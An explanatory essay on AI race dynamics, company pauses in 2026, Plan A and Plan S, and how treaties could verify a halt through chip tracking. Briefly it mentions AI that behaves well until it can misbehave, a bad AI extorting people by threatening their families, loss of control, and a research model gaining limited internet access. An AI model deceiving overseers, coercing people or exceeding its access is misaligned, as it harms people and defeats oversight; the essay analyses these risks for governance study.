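Even if competition made nobody careless, more projects could mean more risk. One reply to Hadshar and Davidson compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains good and bad systems. If a single bad system is enough for a disaster, and n projects each have an independent risk p of building one, the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, this gives 23% for five projects and 40% for ten. The table shows how the figures change under other assumptions.

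| Assumption | 1 project | 5 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between failures | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| All projects succeed or fail together | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent risks, but good systems stop 80% of bad ones | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The second row is based on a 50% chance that all the projects fail or succeed together and a 50% chance that their risks are independent. The similarity between today's models therefore lowers the chance that at least one fails, though it also makes them poor checks on one another. When similar systems do fail, they tend to fail together, which leaves no good system to help.

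The last row drops the assumption that one bad system is enough to cause a disaster. If a lone project's system is bad, there are no good systems to stop it, so the risk stays at 5%. For five projects to be as safe as one, the good systems would have to stop about four in five bad ones, and for ten projects about nine in ten. If a disaster required a majority of five systems to be bad, its probability would be about 0.1%. So with the same 5% risk per project, adding projects can raise or lower the overall risk, depending on how well good systems can defend against bad ones.

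According to the reply, defence would probably be weak. People are easy to kill and care about their families, so an AI could extort what it wanted by threatening a few of them, and engineered diseases seem easier to spread than to stop. A good AI with a three-month lead over a bad one might not have time to build better defences. Good systems would probably do better against cyberattacks, where they can fix weaknesses in advance, than against a new pathogen, where someone has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

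Proponents of having several projects answer that more projects mean more attempts to make AI safe. They would rather have five projects of which two succeed than one project with a two-in-five chance of success. This is convincing only if the two safe AIs can contain the three unsafe ones, or if the successful projects can share their method before the others finish. One proponent later guessed that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

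The formula also leaves out that one project will build many systems. A single project that trains ten models in a row also draws from the urn ten times. But it can stop after a worrying result, study what went wrong and improve its chances before drawing again. Ten separate projects have nobody to make that decision for all of them, unless they agree on a pause or a regulator imposes one.

### Races to the top

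Companies might also compete to be safer. Customers have a selfish reason to prefer an AI that won't cheat them, and a company that develops a cheap and effective safety method makes it harder for the others to claim that none exists. Competitors can test one another's models and publish what they find. If one company showed by experiment that standard training methods produce AI that seeks power, every developer would face pressure to change those methods.

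A voluntary step by one company can become an obligation for its rivals. In 2023, Anthropic published a "Responsible Scaling Policy" that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

But customers reward only the safety they can see. They notice when a model lies about having finished a task, though some keep using it because it is more capable than an honest one. They wouldn't notice a model that behaved well in ordinary use while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that companies may profit from safety if the market or fear of regulation requires it, but warns that fierce competition distorts this calculation. It recommends that companies work together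 on safety research, which would at least stop them from treating useful methods as trade secrets.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic offers the clearest case of a company loosening a commitment. The first version of its policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that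 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

This is good evidence that rivals affected the decision, since the company itself gave them as a reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept in July. But competition may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that rigid requirements can direct 95% of a company's compliance work to things that hardly matter while missing some of the largest risks. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy (2026) also promised more transparency and accountability. A company can sincerely believe that flexible rules are better and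 also find them convenient because they let it keep up with rivals.

Companies have been more willing to accept limits that would also apply to their competitors. In the same essay, Amodei asked for compulsory outside testing of powerful models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. In September he called for "pacing the frontier", and Fudenberg and Koh report that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support. This fits the race models well, since each company would accept a slower race but gains far less from slowing down by itself.

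On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

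The accord tightens safety commitments on paper, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan calculates that if it led companies to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would use some of the extra safety to race faster. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Even if only one of the three companies slowed to the common rule's pace, its rivals would slow a little in response and the risk would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule for everyone would bring.

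### Does a race for dominance defeat its own purpose?

Unlike companies, governments may race because they fear that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the rest. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that this fear is justified, and try to show that it is a reason not to race.

They begin with two assumptions that supporters of an American race have to make. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Its capabilities would have to leap ahead of everyone else's, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and they would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are well informed and act rationally to survive. A state that didn't understand what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race for it.

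If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the danger, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because China would either steal the technology and end the American lead, or fail and have more reason to attack.

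A project that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if the AI gave its owners the assumed military advantage. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it stopped obeying its owners, and the sudden leap in capability would leave them little time to develop new safeguards.

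Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could end the democracy that the United States was racing to protect. The company, project leader or officials who controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A rushed and secret project would also give Congress, the courts and the public little opportunity to prevent one.

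Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to hold back. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above about 11%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. According to *Against racing to AGI*, supporters of racing instead see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper rejects their view.

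The disagreement is mostly about how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman's second example is much more favorable to winning. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, building carries a 10% risk of disaster and waiting carries a 20% risk, so it builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one. A government that put its own risk of losing control at 1% would have to be more than 99% sure. So the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive for leaders who take loss of control, war or a coup seriously, but hardly persuasive for those who don't.

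The argument also does not apply to less ambitious competition, in which a country wants better AI for its economy and army but does not expect it to bring total dominance. Katzke and Futerman accept this and object only to a race for superintelligence. But the same companies, chips and models serve both purposes, so a rival may not be able to tell which one a government has in mind.

### The case for a democratic lead

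Those who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead say that somebody will probably build superintelligence, and that it matters greatly who does. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent, so he wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. The coalition would gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

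Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would also make AI safer, because a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it for safety research at the most dangerous moment and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The 2013 race model supports this argument up to a point, since in it a winner with a larger lead takes more precautions. But the leader can delay only as long as its lead lasts. Seven months would allow a good deal of testing, but might not be enough to discover a new way of controlling a superintelligence.

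In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a country that races might lose, start a war, or lose control of the AI. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over apparently harmless research. An obvious intelligence explosion could change that. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so in a crisis each side might also believe it would win.

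Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan depends on too much going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or lose a war that did only bearable damage. Washington would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly could also produce a dictator in the United States. Amodei's coalition would partly address this last risk, because its members would have to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression. But denying chips to China gives it a reason to see the coalition as a threat, and a lead large enough to allow time for safety work may also be large enough to frighten a rival into acting.

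Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing. They see neither the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race nor public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. If they are right, highly public American preparations for a race could provoke China into starting one. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and a government that waits for proof that China is racing may get it late.

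Their main recommendation, sharing safety research, is useful whoever is ahead. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Governments could share AI safety research in the same way, provided it doesn't also help a rival build a more powerful AI.

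## What would a pause do to the gap between leaders and followers?

A company that pauses to make its AI safer gives its competitors time to catch up, unless they pause too. People who want that company or its country to win see this as the main drawback of a pause. It could help the balance of power, provided the follower doesn't overtake the company and build a lead of its own. The result depends on who stops, and on whether the rules freeze all developers at their current levels or only set a maximum level for everyone.

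### Four forms of pause

Suppose one American company leads the field, a second is two months behind, and a Chinese company is six months behind. All three normally advance at the same pace, so the gaps stay constant.

If only the leader stops, its American rival catches up after two months and the Chinese company after six. The American rival keeps going, so it then takes the lead. The gap between first place and the Chinese company shrinks from six months to four and stays there, however long the first company waits. Without a close American rival, the gap would have closed completely after six months.

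If the US government makes both American companies stop, the Chinese company passes the second one after four months and catches up with the first after six. If the pause lasts a year, the Chinese company ends up six months ahead. The government would have to know the size of the gap to choose the right length for a pause. If it believed the lead was eight months when it was three, and paused the American companies for eight, they would end up five months behind.

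If all three companies stop, the gaps between them stay the same, but the leader has longer to use its advantage. A rival that would normally match the leader's present abilities in six months would take ten and a half years if both halted for ten years. A general halt is therefore safe for the balance of power only if it begins before anyone's lead is decisive.

The fourth form is a common ceiling on capability. Companies below the ceiling can keep improving until they reach it. If it stays at the leader's current level, the Chinese company draws level in six months. If it rises at half the old pace, the leader makes half a month of progress each month while the Chinese company makes a full month, so catching up takes a year. In general, a follower that starts L months behind reaches the ceiling after

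L / (f − v)

months, where f is the follower's speed and v is the speed at which the ceiling rises, both as fractions of the old pace. A follower with too few chips might manage only 0.8 of the old pace. It would then need 20 months to reach a ceiling that rises at half the old pace, and it would never reach one that rises at 0.8 or faster.

| Who accepts the pause | First company compared with China after 6 months | After 12 months | In front after 12 months |
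|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | Level | 6 months behind | The second American company |
| All American companies | Level | 6 months behind | The Chinese company |
| Everyone, with a complete halt | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead | The first company |
| Everyone, with a ceiling that rises at half the old pace | 3 months ahead | Level | All three level |

These figures assume that followers move at the same speed whatever the leader does. In practice, followers read the leader's published research and train on its models' output, so they would probably slow down as they ran out of things to copy. That makes catching up easier than overtaking, which is good for a balance of power. But while a ceiling holds, the leader could keep a hidden lead by improving its training methods and collecting chips, then pull ahead again as soon as the ceiling rises.

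### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 companies tried only the first form, and never completely. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. From 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Even if this second pause had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, a follower would have gained only 11 days on it.

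Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

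Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a quarter of a six-month lead, so he would be right if Anthropic's progress had stopped, but research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if the pretraining run were postponed by six weeks while other research and development went on. The median estimate was two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

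The effect is probably so small because researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, and the run that starts in January benefits. One reader of a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the delay was really a pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the transfer of 100 employees does look like a real sacrifice.

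Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research, and Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this idea in the same forecasting group's model. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because the rule applies to each new model, but they are limited because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that pacing would give an extra year or two.

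Another rule would slow research more directly by limiting the percentage of its compute that a company may spend on capability research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think this would be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since the limit would work immediately and the waiting period would do more in the long run. But a percentage limit wouldn't narrow the gap between companies, because a company with ten times as many chips as its rival could still use ten times as many for research.

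It is unclear how other companies and countries will respond to Anthropic's delay of model training. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a common slowdown. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In November, OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

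Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would slow American companies by law and seek coordination on safety with China, but keep American controls on chip exports. In the formula above, the law reduces v and the export controls reduce f, so China would catch up more slowly than if only the Americans slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. This may be a good way to gain time for safety work, but it is meant to preserve the American lead, so it would not satisfy anyone who fears a dominant United States as well as a dominant China.

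### Plan S and Plan A

The AI Futures Project has described two ways to slow AI development worldwide. Plan S stops the development of more capable AI for an unspecified time. Plan A lets it continue slowly under an agreement between the United States and China. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed year-by-year story of how Plan A might go, intended as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement.

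Under Plan S, all major nations ban AI research strictly enough that it becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. The paper predicts that progress would become at least ten times slower but wouldn't stop. At a tenth of the old pace, a follower six months behind would need five years to reach the leader's present level. So Plan S would preserve today's gaps for a long time, and its supporters would have to be confident that they are harmless. The paper favors a version in which the world first stops, spends several years planning, and then resumes.

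Plan A also begins with a halt. In 2029 the two governments declare where their chips are and stop all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a ceiling. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the ceiling in more detail. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of *AI 2040*. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, but both countries can inspect the data centres they use. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to align a superintelligence.

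Plan A therefore uses two of the four forms in turn, first freezing the gaps and then letting followers close them. It wouldn't feel much like a pause to people living through it, since the economy would be growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan.

### How Plan A would keep projects level

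A ceiling alone would not stop a leader from saving up secret methods. Plan A addresses this with "total research transparency". As Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as the code for training a model, and can run any experiment that one researcher can run. Governments can then see what companies are doing and agree to ban the parts that frighten them. Followers also learn the leader's methods, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

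Required publication also gives companies less reason to race, as in Gan's model, because a company gains little from being first if it has to share each discovery immediately. *AI 2040* extends the rule to other countries, so foreign rivals could read American research only if they shared their own.

In the story, a 2027 American transparency law already limits how far a company's internal models can be ahead of its public ones. That makes it harder for a leading company to extend its lead by keeping its best research tools to itself. The law would also help outsiders find faults in the models companies use for research, since they could test similar public models.

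Under Plan A, followers get the recipe for frontier models and supervised access to them, but not the weights, so they have to train their own. Anyone who had the weights could remove a model's safeguards and perhaps use it to design a biological weapon. A secret project could also use them to start an intelligence explosion. In the paper's default forecast, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything from superintelligence, so a stolen or downloaded model could be all that such a project needed.

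Plan A also tries to make progress come more from larger training runs than from better algorithms. Algorithms are information, so they spread easily and are hard to take back, whereas governments can count chips and, if the agreement fails, destroy them. Relying on larger training runs makes the pace of AI easier to control, but it gives an advantage to whoever has the most chips.

Two countries with equally capable models would not be equally powerful if one had ten times as many chips to run them on. Plan A limits growth in each country's production of chips and robots to a factor of four a year, but if both grow at the same permitted rate, a ten-to-one advantage would remain. Unequal growth would be worse. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would increase about ninefold in a decade.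 Plan A therefore needs economic limits as well as a ceiling on AI, and those limits would have to reflect some agreed view of what a fair balance is.

It is also doubtful whether companies would stay independent. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that *AI 2040* never considers a US government takeover of the AI companies, although politicians would have strong reasons for one. The reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence enough to make this deal with China would hardly leave the technology in private hands. This omission seems serious. After a takeover, transparency could still keep the United States and China level, but dozens of companies would no longer check the power of the governments that owned them.

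### Why choose A over S?

The authors think Plan S is better if the agreement between the two countries is stable and training more capable AI in the early years would either do little for safety or be too dangerous. They think Plan A is better if the agreement is likely to break down and somewhat more capable AI would be safe to build and useful for alignment research. They are uncertain, but they suspect that even a well-run Plan S would collapse within about a decade and start another race. They would rather spend that decade using AI to solve the alignment problem.

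This is a reasonable way to frame the choice, but it omits what each plan does to the gap. If Plan S collapsed, the companies would restart from roughly where they stood, with the old leader in front. If Plan A collapsed after several years, they would restart nearly level. Under the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that would be more dangerous, because a company with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it. Under Bostrom's account of a decisive advantage, it would be safer, because nobody would have a head start. The rivals would also restart at a much higher level of capability, so the danger might arrive within months.

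Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give their own plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

Lifland, also a co-author, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, before any agreement exists. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the pause would serve to show China that the US was serious while the two negotiated Plan A or Plan S. If China insisted on racing, he thinks the US should resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. In the example with three companies, such a pause could last at most six months before China caught up. Negotiators would have to work very fast, and China would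 have some reason to stall, since its position would improve every month.

### Who gains from a pause?

A pause might entrench the leading companies. If governments forbid all new training, a start-up can't build a competitor, and customers have to keep buying from companies that already had a good model when the ban began. A ceiling is better for newcomers because they can build anything below it, especially if other companies have to publish their methods. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose Plan A strongly, since it would take away their advantage. The plan's initial halt is more worrying, because companies that lobbied against the ceiling might welcome the halt and try to prolong it.

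Armies could be an even larger problem. Suppose a treaty stops companies but exempts military research, which continues at a quarter of the old pace. After two years, the army's AI would be six months ahead of anything a citizen, company or court can use. Two great powers with the same exemption might stay balanced against each other while each government gained power over its own people. Plan A avoids a formal exemption by requiring nearly all chips to be in inspected data centres, whoever owns them. In Alexander's worst case, China hides 1.5% of its chips from inspectors and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

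Hidden research is more dangerous under a halt than under a rising ceiling. If everyone else stood still for ten years, a secret project that started level with the leader and progressed at 5% of the old pace would end up six months ahead. If the ceiling rose at 20% of the old pace over the same period, the project would fall 18 months behind. This is one of the better arguments for Plan A over Plan S, and Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. But transparency also helps the covert project, which can read everyone's research while publishing none of its own. It would then progress faster than 5% of the old pace, at least until a shortage of chips became the main obstacle.

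A pause can also store up progress, which researchers call an overhang. If companies stop training but keep buying chips, they can restart with a much larger training run. Suppose the United States and China begin a two-year halt with equal stocks of chips, and the American stock triples each year while the Chinese stock doubles. The American stock grows ninefold and the Chinese stock fourfold, so the United States ends the halt with more than twice as many chips as China. The gap between their models stays the same during the halt but can widen once training resumes.

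Better algorithms can build up in the same way. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes making companies wait before they use a new model internally, but letting them continue training its successor. It gives the overhang as one reason to let training continue, since researchers still have ideas while training is delayed and can use them all at once when it resumes. Anthropic's six-week delay probably has a little of this effect.

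Plan A deliberately enlarges the overhang of chips. It calls for big data centres so that AI can do more safety research, and three years of growth at the permitted rate would multiply annual chip production by 64. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on a single Western project, calls the result "dry tinder". If the agreement failed, the race that followed could be much faster than if nobody had slowed down. In his example, a shortage of chips would normally have prevented an intelligence explosion and kept the risk of extinction at 10%. With the chips already in place, the explosion happens and the risk rises sharply.

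*AI 2040* includes a way to destroy the chips if the deal breaks down. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, accepts that building the data centres is a good idea only if this mechanism works, inspections are reliable, and hidden projects are dangerous enough to justify the hurry. Those conditions are demanding, but several years of safety research would outlast the agreement. A fast race between developers who know how to align their systems might be less dangerous than a slower one between developers who don't. Davidson's objection is strongest if the deal fails early, after the chips have accumulated but before the research has produced much.

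### What restraint costs

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, set out the trade-offs in a 2026 essay. A company or country can "burn" a lead by using it for safety work, or it can drop out of the race. Neither option requires anyone's permission or gives one authority power over the others. But burning a lead provides only as much time for safety work as the developer is ahead. A developer that drops out can focus on safety research that helps everyone, but those still in the race continue to create the danger.

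Collective restraint could provide years for alignment research, but Carlsmith worries that it would concentrate power, because somebody has to decide which research is safe enough to continue and when to permit the next step. A simple ban requires less of this judgement, but it also prevents much of that alignment research. He also fears that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, that a badly designed pause would cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, and that stored-up progress would later reach a society unprepared for it.

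Delay has a downside even if everyone cooperates perfectly, because safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1%. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

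According to Carlsmith, Bostrom favored less delay in 2026, when he counted only the interests of people alive now. On that basis, the best delay is a few years at most, even if the initial risk is as high as 99%. Its length depends on how quickly the risk falls. If waiting doesn't reduce the risk, people gain only the extra time. Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight, so he would accept a longer delay. But he agrees that a very high fixed standard, such as a formal proof of safety, could keep a pause going after it had stopped being useful.

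He would prefer a series of checkpoints to one long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and at every step governments would weigh the benefits of more time against the drawbacks of waiting. Governments would also monitor whether projects outside the agreement were catching up. If they were, it might make sense to relax the standard and let the careful developers move on, so the projects that refused to join would partly set the pace for those that had joined.

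## Could rivals agree on a pause and check that it is kept?

Governments that pause together must either trust that nobody is secretly carrying on or have some way to find out. In the race that Katzke and Futerman describe, trust is the main obstacle, because each side would rather hold back if the other does. Many sceptics about a pause think the problem is worse, because they expect a state to do better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will stop.

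### When racing always looks better

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* can produce either situation. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which is a disaster for both. A pausing state takes enough care to avoid that risk entirely, but it moves more slowly. Each side loses C in a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything when W is 1.

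Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. A state that races while its rival pauses wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/σ)),

where σ measures how unpredictable the race is. With σ at 0.1, the lone racer wins 82% of the time. Suppose that W and C are both 1, so a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a disaster −1. The lone racer can then expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57. The table shows one state's expected payoff in all four combinations, calculated from the model's formula.

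| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| This state races | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Racing gives the higher number in both columns. The rival faces the same numbers, so both race and expect 0.28 each, although each could have had 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind.

### When a pause becomes the better choice

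The dilemma disappears if disaster is bad enough (high C) or if winning matters little enough (low W). In the model, with two equal states and σ at 0.1, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival when C is at least 2.59W − 1. It should pause even if the rival races when C is at least 9.86W − 1. If the winner takes everything, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

| Case | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best choice |
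|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster worse (C = 3, W = 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| Disaster far worse (C = 10, W = 1) | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |
| Smaller prize (C = 1, W = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.49 | Do what the rival does |
| Much smaller prize (C = 1, W = 0.15) | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.64 | Pause |

If disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, each state does best by matching its rival's choice, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A state should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than about 48% likely to pause too, which takes more trust than the 11% in their example. If disaster is ten times as bad, trust hardly matters, because a state does slightly better by pausing alone than by joining the race.

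Governments could also try to make winning less valuable. A treaty that guaranteed the loser access to advanced AI and safety from attack would lower W, if the loser believed it. But W is close to 1 for any government that expects the winner to rule the world permanently. The states most afraid of domination therefore have the strongest reason to race, unless they are also very afraid of losing control of the AI.

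Greater uncertainty favours a pause. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lone racer's chance of winning falls from 82% to 68%, and the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. A gap between the states can leave only the leader willing to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of races in which both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader should pause whatever the follower does, since it still has a 62% chance of winning if only the follower races. The follower should race whatever the leader does, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

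The model probably makes pausing look too good, since it assumes that a pause removes the whole 15% risk. It also assumes that the race happens only once, so a loser never builds a dangerous superintelligence of its own later. In practice, the choice to pause depends on how bad leaders believe a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents evidence that their concern is growing, such as the founding of government AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than it looked.

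In every version of the model, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. The difficulty is that either might cheat. Inspections don't have to be perfect to make cheating less attractive, but they need some chance of catching it early enough for the other state to resume the race on equal terms. With the payoffs in the first table, a state does better by keeping the pause if that chance is above about 24%. For a government that thinks disaster is no worse than losing, the chance needs to be 72%.

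### Finding the chips

The most detailed draft treaty comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They expect those two countries to influence most others to join. Other countries would have to join eventually, because a halt by the two leaders alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

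Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for a shared and slowly rising ceiling on capability, relies on controlling chips because they are the part of AI development that is hardest to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The main designers are Nvidia and Huawei, and the main manufacturers are TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, according to Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, these companies would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check what leaves the factories.

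Chips already in use are harder to find. Sales records show who bought them, and governments can require the owners to report where they are. Intelligence agencies can look for chips the owners don't report. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and gives off a similar amount of heat, so it shows up in power records and satellite images. Scher and colleagues also propose using whistleblowers and surprise inspections of suspicious sites. They reject voluntary registration because each country would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

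They also insist on finding old chips, even though new production will soon outnumber them. The danger of a secret project depends on how many chips it has, not on its share of the world's total.

### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Plan A would move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres that the other country can audit. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors permanent physical access, at least until engineers can build tamper-proof monitors into the chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

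Inspectors mainly need to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model for its users. Training requires large groups of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, so one option is to limit the connections between chips. Another is to log the data centre's output and rerun a random sample of requests on a trusted computer. If the answers match the log, and the logged work accounts for the chips' time, little capacity is left for secret training. If 1% of the logged requests were fakes, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

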